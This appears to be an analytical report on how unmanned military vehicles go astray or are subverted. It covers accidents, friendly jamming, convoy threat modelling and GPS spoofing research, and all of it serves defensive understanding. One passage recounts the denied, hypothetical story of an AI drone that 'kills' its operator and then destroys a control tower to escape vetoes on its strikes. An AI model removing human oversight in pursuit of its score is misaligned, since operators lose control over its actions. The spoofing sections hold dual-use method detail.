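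The cause remains uncertain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'*, experts thought either the ground transmitter or the aircraft's receiver had failed. In either case, the engine and controls still worked, and the aircraft apparently had no useful fallback for losing the radio link.

On 2 August 2010, the Fire Scout helicopter was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field in Maryland, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. As a fallback, the software should then have returned the helicopter to base, but it flew north-west into the restricted airspace around the capital.

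Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who commanded North American air defence, had to consider whether to shoot down the runaway helicopter or let it run out of fuel and hope it came down in a field. Fighters were about to take off when the operators regained control after 20 minutes by switching to another ground control station, according to Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). The helicopter had covered about 23 miles and was still at least 40 miles from Washington, a little over half an hour away at that speed.

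The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted flights and wrote a fix. The Register's *'Software error' sends droid off military reservation* (2010) adds that the error had combined with a user's action. If so, the flaw could have gone unnoticed through many flights, even when the link dropped, until an operator happened to take that action before losing the link.

### Drone boats in California

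Two accidents in the summer of 2025 involved the small autonomous boats that the US Navy hopes to operate in swarms. On 23 June a support boat was towing one of these drones out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

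A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the vehicle had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The outlet's article, *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, reports that the Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had produced the command. The remedy depends on the cause, since better training might help with an operator who pressed the wrong key but not with software that sent an order to the wrong boat.

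The second accident happened in July, during a test meant to show off the Navy's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the two boats. In August, Reuters published videos and cited a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

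That account comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The unit gave no public reason and L3Harris stood by its product, so the pause is weak evidence about where the fault lay.

### A fighter that miscalculated its own weight

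On 6 April 2026 the YFQ-42A, a prototype unmanned fighter that the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed jets, crashed shortly after take-off. The manufacturer's statement, *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026), attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed by 21 May.

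This is a borderline case. The aircraft was destroyed, so on a strict reading it broke down and was not subverted. But no part had to fail for this to happen, because the autopilot's calculations did not match the aircraft it was flying.

Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) places the fault in a newly designed autopilot. General Atomics has logged more than nine million flight hours with its older Predator line, but hours flown with old software are poor evidence about new software, even when the same company writes both.

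Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash vindicated a policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. The policy is sensible as long as the tests recreate the conditions that expose faults. An ordinary take-off was enough to expose the fault in this case, but the Fire Scout's flaw seems to have needed a coincidence, which tests might not reproduce.

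### Jamming by friendly troops

In Ukraine, the most common accidental interference probably comes from a vehicle's own side. Baker interviewed Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator whose unit had recently experienced such interference, for Business Insider. Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones use some of the same frequencies as Russia's Zala drones, so a Ukrainian jammer aimed at a Zala also disrupts any Shark nearby. More than 60 drones may be flying over a single mile of front. Infantry who can't tell whose drone is overhead sometimes panic and jam every frequency they can.

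Russian forces have the same problem. Ukrainian News' *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems* repeats a Forbes report in which the analyst Samuel Bendett said Russia lost about half of its drones to its own electronic warfare. Bendett blamed poor coordination between drone crews and jamming crews. The figure is rough, since he was passing on a statistic he had come across. It also counts disabled drones, most of which presumably crashed or lost contact. Only those that flew on somewhere harmful count as inadvertently subverted.

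Crowded frequencies also sometimes cause operators to receive video from someone else's drone, through no action of their own. An operator who mistook this video for his own drone's could steer by it and misdirect the drone, even though its command link and navigation were working properly. Baker reports switched feeds but no crashes resulting from them.

### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

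The best-known story of accidental loss of control describes an event that never happened. On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations. In his telling, the drone earned points for destroying air-defence sites, but a human operator could veto each strike. The drone killed the operator to remove the veto. When it was instructed not to kill the operator, it destroyed the control tower that relayed the operator's orders.

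The Air Force denied the story the next day. Spokesperson Ann Stefanek called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton also corrected himself, but added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how often this happens, but it does illustrate a badly specified goal. The imagined drone maximises exactly the score its designers gave it, so it has no fault in the ordinary sense. They wanted it to destroy air defences subject to the operator's judgement, but they scored it only on the destruction.

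Critics of autonomous weapons treated the story of the simulation as a reason to restrict them. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023), a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, replies that even if the simulation had been real, finding such behaviour is the purpose of testing. A drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review and go back for more work. Wood also warns that if every embarrassing result brings calls for cancellation, developers will learn to hide their results.

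He is right that it is better to discover bad behaviour in simulation than in the field. But his argument is a stronger case for testing than for trusting a system that has passed. A drone penalised for attacking its operator may find another way to earn the same score, as Hamilton's second step with the control tower suggests. Penalising one bad behaviour may remove it without correcting the goal, and testers can only penalise behaviours they have thought of or seen.

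The public record contains no confirmed case of a badly specified goal misdirecting a military vehicle. The oil-depot strike at Rēzekne may be the closest example, if the Latvian officer who suspected the drones' target-recognition software was right. If the software was programmed to look for oil tanks without checking which country they were in, it would have been working as programmed when it selected the depot.

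### Sorting the causes

The cases differ a good deal in how well anyone has established their causes.

| Cause | Example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Fire Scout, 2010; YFQ-42A, 2026 | Strong: the Navy and the maker each identified a fault and changed the software |
| Mistaken or misrouted command | Towed drone boat, June 2025 | The Navy confirmed the command but not where it came from |
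| Failed radio equipment | Hellcat, 1956 | Either the transmitter or the receiver |
| Friendly jamming | Shark drones in Ukraine | Operators' accounts, mostly of lost links |
| Failed handover between controllers | Drone-boat collision, July 2025, possibly | One anonymous source, who described a communication breakdown |
| Badly specified goal | Rēzekne, May 2026, possibly | One officer's hypothesis |

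In a handover, one crew passes control of a vehicle to another crew, or an operator passes it to autonomy software. For a moment, both parties may believe they have control, or neither may. The public accounts of the drone boats lack the detail to show whether this happened. Handover can also rescue a vehicle, as it did when the Fire Scout's operators moved to a second station.

Several of these accidents had more than one cause. A software flaw and a user's action combined in the Fire Scout case, and Reuters' source described a similar mixture for the boats. A force that records only one cause for each accident will tend to fix that cause and leave the others in place.

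### What official guidance recommended

Most of these causes appear in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which engineers and managers from the armed services, NASA, industry and universities wrote for people buying unmanned systems. It lists nine top-level mishaps, beginning with unintended movement, accidental weapon release and firing on unintended targets. Its list of typical safety concerns includes "enemy jamming or taking control" along with lost communications and battle damage, so the guide treats a hostile takeover as another way a vehicle can become unsafe.

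Nineteen design rules follow. A vehicle should respond only to valid commands from an authorised controller, who should be able to abort an operation and return it to a safe state if possible. If the command link fails or becomes corrupted, the vehicle should go into a state chosen beforehand. To prevent a single slip or garbled signal from firing a weapon, firing should require at least two independent messages in the right order, each from a separate action by the controller, with at least one coming from outside the launching vehicle.

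The guide also tells designers to keep power away from the propulsion system until as late as practical. Following that rule would probably have prevented one of the later accidents, the capsizing, because a boat under tow with its engine isolated could not have started on a stray command. In another, the Fire Scout had a planned response to a lost link, as the guide requires, but flew off anyway, which shows that designers also need evidence that the software obeys the rules.

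The guide was advisory, and existing policy gave it little support. It compared its rules with more than 115 policy and guidance documents and found that twelve appeared in neither Pentagon-wide nor service policy. The twelve included the rules on valid commands, aborting, and requiring two messages to fire.

Fixed rules work less well as vehicles become more autonomous. The USAF Scientific Advisory Board's *Air Force Communications in the Future Operating Environment* (2019) sets out the terms of reference for three studies, including one on unintended behaviour in autonomous systems, due in 2020. The board noted that as a system takes in more inputs and adapts in more ways, the range of its possible behaviour can become unknowable. It asked the study team to survey and classify past failures and recommend better software design and fault detection. The team was also to look beyond simple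 run-time limiters, which stop a system at a set boundary, and to judge whether its proposals would withstand an adversary's countermeasures.

Two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, briefed the board that February. *T&E Contributions to Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Porter and Wojton, 2020) mainly recommends that testers learn how a system makes its decisions, so that they can infer what it will do in situations they have not tried. Porter and Wojton expected unintended behaviour to arise when one decision-making system meets another, and wanted testers to model those encounters. The collision five years later between boats from two makers looks like a simple example. Porter and Wojton also thought that systems that keep changing after fielding were probably beyond current technology, and suggested borrowing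 from the way people renew professional certificates.

### How an enemy can use an accident

According to the board's terms of reference, adversaries may cause further unintended behaviour by inserting misleading data into a system's inputs or by attacking its decision processes.

Suppose, for illustration, that a helicopter loses its command link once in every 50 flying hours, and that a software flaw sends it the wrong way one time in 20 when that happens. It will stray about once in 1,000 flying hours, which its owners might tolerate. But an enemy with a jammer can cut the link at will, so the rarity of accidental link losses no longer protects the helicopter. Each time the enemy cuts the link, there is a one-in-20 chance that the helicopter strays, and an enemy that jams a formation of 20 should expect to divert one.

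An enemy could supply some triggers more easily than others. Wood describes a flight of F-22 fighters whose computers crashed when they crossed the international date line in 2007. The aircraft lost their navigation, their fuel systems and some communications, but the pilots got home. In principle, an enemy could trigger a similar flaw in an unmanned vehicle thousands of miles from the date line, if the vehicle accepted a false position on the other side. The 1956 failure would be harder to exploit deliberately, because an enemy could have blocked the Hellcat's radio but could not have chosen its course.

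Investigators may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. A log that records only "engine start received" looks the same whether an operator made a mistake, software misrouted the order or an intruder forged it. Physical access to the equipment helps a great deal. The Navy could examine the returned Fire Scout and both ground stations, and found the fault within weeks, whereas Estonian investigators had only wreckage and witnesses and could not establish who or what had diverted the drone in Tartu County. Even a confirmed software fault does not entirely rule out an attack, because someone may have triggered it on purpose.

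This complicates Wood's case for openness about failures. Other operators need to know about a fault to avoid it, but an enemy can learn from a public description which conditions to create. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights before it discussed the anomaly in public, and said little about how the flaw worked. A fleet at war can't simply stop flying while engineers rewrite the software, so an enemy who has read the accident report could exploit the fault until every vehicle is corrected.

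## How to describe the threat to a particular vehicle

A threat model is a written statement of who might subvert a vehicle, with what access and skill, and for what purpose. Anyone responsible for a vehicle needs one, because the public record mostly covers stray aircraft and offers little guidance about other machines. Almost anything with a computer in it might be hacked. To act on that risk, an engineer has to know which misbehaviour would matter, which parts could cause it and who could reach those parts.

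To describe the threat to a particular vehicle, analysts first list the outcomes the commander cannot accept. They then trace the functions that could produce those outcomes, list who could reach those functions, add accidents that could cause the same outcomes, and rank the results.

### The example: a truck in a convoy

The US Army's Autonomous Ground Resupply programme aimed to move supplies with fewer soldiers, partly by letting trucks drive without crews. The Army assessed the system for vulnerabilities before fielding it. *Assessing autonomy vulnerabilities in military vehicles* (Lennon and Childers, 2017) uses the system to illustrate a general process for finding weaknesses in a vehicle's autonomous decision-making. This focus is useful because an assessor who checks only radios and passwords will miss flaws that lead a truck to make bad decisions from good data. Lennon and Childers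 deliberately described none of the weaknesses found in the real system, so outsiders can't tell how many the process finds or misses.

A second study is more open because it concerns no real vehicle. *Driverless Vehicle Security*, Bates's 2019 master's thesis at Royal Holloway, University of London, covers fully driverless supply trucks in a desert war zone, facing a skilled enemy with funding up to government level. Bates starts from published attacks on civilian cars and asks which of them would help such an enemy. The resulting ratings are one author's informed judgements, not measurements.

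The threat also depends on the type of convoy. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army could save lives with machine autonomy and unmanned ground vehicle (UGV)* (2020) summarises three arrangements studied by the research organisation RAND: all the trucks are unmanned, soldiers drive a lead truck that unmanned trucks follow, or a soldier sits in each follower to monitor the automation. A soldier in the driver's seat might notice a wrong turn. Unmanned followers have nobody to notice and depend on the lead truck, so an enemy who can imitate that truck may be able to redirect all of them.

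In this example, one crewed truck leads five unmanned ones along 80 kilometres of desert road at night, carrying fuel, ammunition and water. The convoy and all its numbers are illustrative.

### Listing the unacceptable outcomes

The list has to come from the people who will rely on the vehicle. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) describes a structured meeting for this purpose, called a War Room. One such meeting brought together two commanders, two designers of a small reconnaissance drone and an analyst who led the discussion. The participants agreed on the mission's purpose, then on what would count as success, failure and an unacceptable result. The analyst also asked what they would do if the drone lost various abilities in flight.

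The commanders worried most about losing people or equipment because the drone had supplied wrong information or none. Their next concerns were losing classified technology and then harm from an out-of-control drone. They cared much less about losing the drone itself. The designers said that losing the video would end the mission, whereas losing GPS would compromise it but not necessarily end it, because an inertial system would take over. Carter and colleagues concluded that the integrity of the video feed should get top priority. An engineer who had started from the well-known weakness of satellite navigation might have spent the money on protecting GPS instead.

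For the convoy, a similar meeting might produce six outcomes:

- Several followers leave the route together.
- A truck drives into people.
- A truck carries its cargo to the enemy.
- The enemy takes an intact truck when it halts.
- A truck that has been in enemy hands infects the rest of the fleet.
- The trucks' own equipment gives away the convoy's plans.

None of these entries mentions a hacker or a method. "An enemy takes over the brakes" would be a worse entry, because it would lead analysts to focus on one cause of a collision and neglect the others. Late delivery matters to the commander, but it isn't on the list because spare trucks and earlier departures can deal with most of it.

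The list should also extend beyond the vehicle. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, advise owners to identify what they are protecting, from whom, and what the damage might be. They point out that an attacker may be interested in an uncrewed vehicle only because it is the least-protected way into its owner's network. For the truck, that network could include the computers that schedule supplies for a whole brigade.

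### Tracing the functions behind each outcome

Carter and colleagues used a modified form of STPA-Sec to trace outcomes to parts. STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson adapted from safety engineering, treats a loss as a failure of control. A person or computer gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, often because of a misunderstanding of the situation. This can happen even when every component is working. The analysts draw the levels of control and mark the commands going down and the reports coming back up. For the drone, the levels ran from the mission planner through the operator and autopilot to the servos and camera.

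For each command, they then ask what happens if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when it is unsafe, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon.

A command telling a truck to follow the vehicle ahead can cause harm in several ways. If the command never arrives, the truck is left alone in the desert. If it arrives when the vehicle ahead is not the lead truck, the follower goes wherever that vehicle goes. If it arrives too early, the truck may set off before the crew has checked the road. If it lasts too long, five trucks may follow the lead truck into a ditch when its driver swerves to avoid gunfire.

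Each dangerous case then becomes a rule, such as "a follower shall not move behind a vehicle that it has not positively identified in the last few seconds". This rule covers both a forged identity and a civilian truck that joins the line in a dust cloud. Engineers can decide later how the follower should identify its leader. A tester can try to make the follower break the rule.

But a diagram of commands can omit physical connections, so analysts also need the wiring diagram. Bates notes that a modern car has between 70 and 100 electronic control units, most of them on a shared internal network called the CAN bus. An attacker who gets into a minor unit, such as the entertainment system, may therefore be able to reach the engine or brakes. Analysts who trace only the functions meant to affect braking would leave out the entertainment system.

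### Listing who can reach those functions

Bates scores each attack from 0 to 3 on five scales, and a higher score means the attack is harder. Expertise runs from a layman to several experts. Knowledge of the system runs from public information to secrets that only a few people hold, such as software signing keys. The window of opportunity runs from unlimited access to having to take the vehicle apart. The other two scales are equipment and cost.

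The scales are more useful when the analysts apply them to particular people. For the convoy, these might include:

- **A fighter at the roadside** who has no technical skill but knows that the trucks stop for pedestrians.
- **An electronic warfare team** near the road, with good equipment but only a few minutes while the convoy passes.
- **A mechanic or contractor** who can connect a computer to the truck's maintenance port for hours without arousing suspicion.
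- **A programmer at a supplier** who may have years, but cannot know where the truck will be on a given night.
- **A laboratory with a captured truck**, which has all the time it needs.

The captured truck changes the other entries. An electronic warfare team might need restricted knowledge of how the followers recognise their leader, and the laboratory may be able to supply it after examining the truck. The analysts should therefore score every route twice, once for an enemy who has never examined a truck and once for an enemy who has.

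Routine also determines who has access to a vehicle. Bates reports that busy military bases do not strictly account for vehicles, and that technicians do not routinely check where a vehicle has been before connecting it to diagnostic equipment. If so, an enemy who captured a truck and sent it back would not need to forge its travel history. Sheh and colleagues include possible attackers with no stake in the war, such as extortionists and activists who want publicity. These people are unlikely to intercept a vehicle on a desert road, but they could reach a depot's network from anywhere.

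### Adding the accidental routes

For each outcome, the analysts next ask how it could happen without enemy action. All five followers might leave the road because a planner loaded last week's route. A friendly jammer could corrupt a truck's position reading, as jammers do to drones in Ukraine. Dust could cover a sensor just before someone walks into the road. When the lead crew changes over at a halt, each driver might assume the other has told the followers to wait.

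These entries belong in the same table as the attacks, partly because they show the enemy's easier options. Someone with access to the planning computer could load the wrong route file on purpose, without defeating any encryption.

### Checking the list against known attacks

Much of the published work starts with attacks that researchers already know. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) narrows 25,390 articles to 547 for close study. It rates attacks by likelihood and severity in seven phases of a drone's operation, from planning to post-landing checks, including a separate phase for emergencies. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) sorts the threats to civilian off-the-shelf drones by whether they affect hardware, software, communications or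 sensors.

Such catalogues include attacks that a room of commanders and truck designers would never think of, such as a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has room for and may end up running an attacker's code. Sorting the attacks by phase also helps readers remember that an attack can begin in the workshop. But a catalogue can include only published attacks, and armed forces keep their best methods secret. It also repeats mistakes in the published record. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, present Iran's capture of the RQ-170 as an established case of jamming and spoofing, although the cause is still disputed.

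The larger problem is that a catalogue of attacks leaves out the vehicle's mission, so it gives no basis for ranking one spoofed sensor above another. It can also miss a harmful outcome that requires no break-in. The attack that Bates rates highest for capturing a truck is a person walking in front of it. The truck correctly detects the person and stops as designed, which allows the enemy to capture it.

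Outcome-first analysis has the opposite weakness. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applies three methods to the same model of a ship. Using STPA-Sec, the analysts identified 17 unsafe control actions and could see that a compromised engine controller might cause several of them, but the method did not show how anyone would compromise the controller. It also did not cover confidentiality, so it might well miss a truck that leaks the convoy's plans.

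STRIDE, Microsoft's threat checklist, filled in much of what STPA-Sec had missed. For each component, analysts consider six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving a trace), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. But STRIDE leaves out safety, and its ratings were very subjective. The paper recommends using the threats found with STRIDE as input to the other methods. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2020) also found that STPA-Sec could overlook essential security issues, and recommended combining it with threat models that follow the movement of data.

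This evidence is fairly thin. The ship study compares the methods only on paper, and nobody attacked a ship to see which list was more accurate. Carter and colleagues worked through a hypothetical mission and left testing for later. Still, the two approaches have different enough weaknesses that using both makes sense. For the truck, the analysis should be organized around the commander's outcomes. The analysts should then go through a catalogue entry by entry, checking whether each attack opens a new route to one of those outcomes. An attack that leads to none of them can wait, unless it reveals an outcome the commander forgot.

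Language models can do some of the drafting. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that a model wrote 50 scenarios of how losses could occur with aircraft and drones, and that 49 were correct and useful. That is a good result, but it covers only the scenarios the model wrote, and any it missed are more worrying.

### Ranking by likelihood and severity

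No force can guard every route equally, so the analysts have to rank them. They usually score how likely each event is and how bad it would be, then combine the two scores. Bates adds up the five difficulty scores and converts the total into a threat level, which represents likelihood. A second score covers the effects on safety, money, operations, politics, and privacy and law. A grid then combines the threat level and the second score into a rating of low, medium or high.

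In Bates's thesis, a person stepping in front of the truck gets 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which makes it a high risk. Luring a truck into an enemy camp with false satellite signals gets 1 and 3, a low risk. Returning a captured truck to infect the fleet gets 1 for likelihood and 4 for impact, the highest impact of any attack in the thesis, but rates only medium. Bates acknowledges that a sufficiently difficult attack will not rate above medium, however severe its consequences.

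This way of ranking is reasonable for accidents, but likelihood is a much poorer guide to an opponent who can choose when to attack. The threat level measures how hard an attack is, not how often it will happen. An enemy may spend two years preparing a difficult attack and use it once, on the night before an offensive, when the front line most needs ammunition. If the defenders block the easiest route, the enemy will probably move to the next easiest, so acting on the ranking changes the likelihoods.

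Expected loss can be a misleading way to rank threats, as some invented figures show. Suppose the followers make 4,800 truck journeys a year, and a truck accidentally leaves its route on one journey in 2,000. The army then loses about 2.4 trucks a year, at scattered times. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance that an enemy diverts all 20 followers on the road on one night. The expected loss from this attack is 2 trucks a year, so the accident ranks slightly higher. But the army can cope with losing one truck every five months, while losing 20 on the first night of an offensive might decide a battle. The ranking also depends on the 10% figure, which is little more than a guess about what the enemy intends.

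Adding up difficulty scores can also give very different attacks the same total. An attack that needs a secret signing key but is otherwise trivial scores 3, the same as one that is slightly awkward in three respects. The first is impossible until the key leaks, and then it becomes easy. An attacker has to meet every requirement, so the defender learns more from the hardest one than from the total.

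A better way to rank deliberate attacks is by severity first, assuming the enemy attacks when it would do the most harm, and then by how easy the attack is for the enemy. Ranking by severity alone would lead the army to guard against every conceivable catastrophe while neglecting easy attacks, such as fighters walking up to its trucks. If analysts set a route aside because the enemy lacks something, they should record that assumption, such as "no enemy has our signing keys", so that somebody notices when it stops being true.

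### The finished table

Ranked this way, the illustrative convoy gives the following table. Each row includes an accidental route where there is an obvious one.

| Outcome | Route | Access needed | Consequence | First safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A returned truck infects the fleet | Malicious software spreads through the maintenance port; by accident, a technician's infected drive | Possession of one truck, or a job in the workshop | Any truck may misbehave at a time the enemy chooses | Isolate and inspect any truck with unexplained hours before connecting it |
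| Several followers leave the route together | False messages from the "lead truck", or an altered route file; by accident, an old file | Radio range and knowledge of the messages, or access to the planning computer | Up to five trucks and their ammunition lost in one night | Followers verify who sent each message and stop if they leave an agreed corridor |
| A truck drives into people | Deceived or blinded sensors; by accident, dust or a software fault | A position near the road | Deaths, and probably the suspension of all driverless convoys | A separate, simple emergency brake and a speed limit near people |
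| The enemy takes an intact truck at a halt | A person steps into the road; by accident, debris | None beyond standing there | Loss of cargo; the enemy can study the design | Keep halted trucks within sight of armed soldiers |
| A truck carries its cargo to the enemy | False satellite positions; by accident, friendly jamming | A transmitter near the route and knowledge of how the truck navigates | One truck and its load | Compare satellite position with wheel and inertial measurements |
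| The convoy's plans leak | The enemy switches on a microphone or reads stored journeys | Radio range, or a captured truck | An ambush | Remove microphones and erase journey records after each trip |

Another commander might put the third row first, particularly if the road ran through a town. The civilian scheme weights safety ten times as heavily as operations. Bates weights it only three times as heavily, on the grounds that soldiers in a war zone already face mortal danger and deserts contain few other people. That weighting is defensible in a desert but would be hard to justify in a city, and readers who saw only the final ratings would not know Bates had chosen it.

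The fourth row has no good technical answer yet. Bates considers teaching the truck to tell fighters from civilians, but that would invite the enemy to fake surrender. Bates also considers letting the truck drive on regardless of people outside a designated safe zone, but that could kill a child who ran into the road. Soldiers in the lead truck can handle this better than software can, which is a reason to prefer convoys with a crewed lead truck for now.

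Some safeguards create new threats, which add rows. Bates considered several ways to make a captured truck destroy itself, including a remote signal from headquarters, but declined to recommend any without more research. An enemy who learned how to send the signal could destroy the whole supply fleet. Analysts therefore have to repeat the tracing step after choosing safeguards. *Driverless Vehicle Security for Military Applications* (Bates and Akram, 2020) recommends removing the entertainment system from trucks that carry only cargo. This change has few drawbacks, and it removes the microphones and closes a route to the brakes.

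The table also needs an owner and a date. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) warns that pressure to use automated trucks may build before the Army has solved their problems, because the trucks would put fewer soldiers at risk. A written list of unguarded attack routes helps a commander under that pressure more than a general worry about hacking does.

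### A cheap drone and an armed aircraft

The same six outcomes rank differently for a small scout drone that its unit expects to lose within a few weeks. Capture ranks near the bottom, provided the drone stores no keys or locations that would help the enemy. A collision is also less serious because the drone is light. False information ranks first, as it did for Carter and colleagues' commanders, because soldiers may walk into an ambush that the drone's pictures failed to show. The best first safeguard may be a second drone of a different make, which costs less than hardening the first.

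A flaw shared by the whole fleet still ranks near the top even though each drone is cheap, because an enemy can buy or recover as many as it needs to study. Adding a warhead changes the ranking again. The Ukrainian attack drones that strayed into the Baltic states were expendable, but they could have killed people on the ground.

For an armed aircraft, the worst outcome is an attack on friendly troops or civilians, worse even than mission failure. Carter and colleagues give the example of a strike in which commanders would rather miss the target than cause friendly casualties. From this they derive the rule that nobody may issue a command to fire while friendly forces are in the target area. They then work backwards to one way the rule could be broken, in which an enemy cuts off part of the sensor data, the sensors show no friendly troops, and the operator fires. The enemy can do this with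 a simple attack, without controlling the aircraft or the weapon, and a likelihood-and-severity table might list that attack only as a loss of video.

Safeguards that suit the truck may not suit the aircraft. If something seems wrong, a truck can usually stop, at the risk of capture, but an aircraft has to keep flying. It can still hold its fire, so the first safeguard should protect the decision to fire even when navigation and communications have failed. Bates expected a ground vehicle carrying explosives or hundreds of rounds of ammunition to score very differently from a supply truck, too. If the Army mounts a gun on a resupply truck, the analysts will have to start again from the list of outcomes.

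## False navigation signals and forged commands

Two of the routes of attack in the convoy table require little more than a radio transmitter and some knowledge of the truck. An enemy can send false satellite signals to change where the truck's computer places it on the map, or forged orders to change its destination. Good defences against forged orders exist, but many operators leave them switched off. False positions are harder to stop because a satellite receiver only receives signals and cannot challenge the sender.

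### How a counterfeit signal displaces the genuine one

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a code along with the time of transmission. The receiver measures how long the code took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. Because the receiver's clock is slightly wrong, it needs at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the clock error. An error of one millionth of a second in an arrival time changes the measured distance by about 300 metres.

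Civil GPS signals use public codes and carry no proof of origin. They are also very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, so a transmitter on a nearby hill can easily overpower them.

A crude spoofer jams the genuine signals so that the receiver finds the counterfeits when it searches again. This leaves clues, because the receiver loses its position and then reports a sudden jump. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, describe a subtler method. The counterfeit signal starts out aligned with the genuine one at the target's antenna, so the computed position doesn't change. When the counterfeit becomes slightly stronger, the receiver's tracking circuits follow it. The spoofer then gradually shifts the counterfeit's timing, which moves the reported position without any loss of signal.

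### Why steering is harder than misleading

An autopilot moves the vehicle until its reported position matches its target. If the target is *w* and the reported position has a false shift of *o*, the vehicle settles at *w* − *o*. For example, if a hovering drone's reported position shifts 100 metres north, the drone flies 100 metres south to correct an error that doesn't exist.

To bring the drone to a chosen point *c*, the enemy needs a shift of exactly *w* − *c*, so it must know *w*. On a real mission, *w* keeps moving along a route that the enemy may not know. The enemy also has to track the drone to within metres, because capturing the receiver breaks the autopilot's feedback loop. Shepard and colleagues explain that the spoofer's operator then has to take the autopilot's place. They concluded that fine control of a drone is difficult, though making it crash is not. This fits the Baltic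 diversions, most of which look like scattering rather than steering to a chosen point.

### The Texas experiments

Iran's claim to have captured an American RQ-170 by spoofing led a group at the University of Texas at Austin to test how hard this would be with a drone that used civil GPS. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the group took its own Hornet Mini to White Sands Missile Range. The Hornet Mini was an unmanned helicopter of about 10 pounds, similar to those police forces used. Its navigation software combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetic compass and inertial sensors.

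The drone hovered at about 60 feet while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The counterfeit signals captured the receiver at once. The spoofer then introduced a false velocity, and the drone moved the opposite way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, the spoofer simulated a climb, which made the drone descend towards the ground while a safety pilot stood by to take over. Together, these tests and others at the university demonstrated short-term control in all three dimensions.

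The descent is the most useful detail for a defender. The drone ignored GPS height and measured its height with the altimeter, but its software still used GPS vertical speed to predict height between altimeter readings, and that was enough to bring it down. Engineers who protect only the position reading may therefore miss other ways satellite data affects the controls.

The test was easier than an attack in war because the target hovered at a known place and its owners were running the spoofer. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) described the result as the takeover of an "unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". The researchers had anticipated such doubts by noting that the drone was in its standard configuration, as sold. Both descriptions can be true, since many drones on sale had no protection.

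Kerns, Shepard and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They distinguished overt spoofing from covert spoofing, which tries to avoid alarms in both the receiver and the navigation software. They analysed covert capture of a moving target and simulated what a spoofer could do afterwards. In a field test, they captured a helicopter drone and gained "rudimentary control" of it, but the drone then built up navigation errors it could not recover from and crashed. The experiments are strong evidence that a spoofer can capture an unprotected drone, but they did not include flying one to a distant landing site.

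In 2012 the Texas group estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a comparable spoofer from scratch in a year. Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) note in *GNSS-WASP* that people can now generate false signals with free software and inexpensive radios, although aligning those signals precisely with a moving target still takes skill.

### Attacks on swarms

A group of drones can detect spoofing in a way that a single drone cannot, by comparing the drones' computed positions with their measured spacing. If one transmitter spoofs the whole group, every drone computes nearly the same position, which contradicts the measured spacing.

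GNSS-WASP, an attack that Tibaldo and colleagues built at ETH Zurich, removes this clue. It uses a separate transmitter for each imitated satellite, with at least four transmitters, and places each one in line with its satellite but much lower. The reported positions of all receivers in the area then shift by nearly the same amount, so the attacker can move the swarm while its reported shape stays almost the same. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the swarm is, not the position of each drone. In a test with real receivers about 10 metres apart and a kilometre from the attack's reference point, the reported spacing was wrong by 0.97 metres on average, which could pass for ordinary satellite error. In simulation, four receivers arranged in a square failed to detect the attack over an area of one square kilometre.

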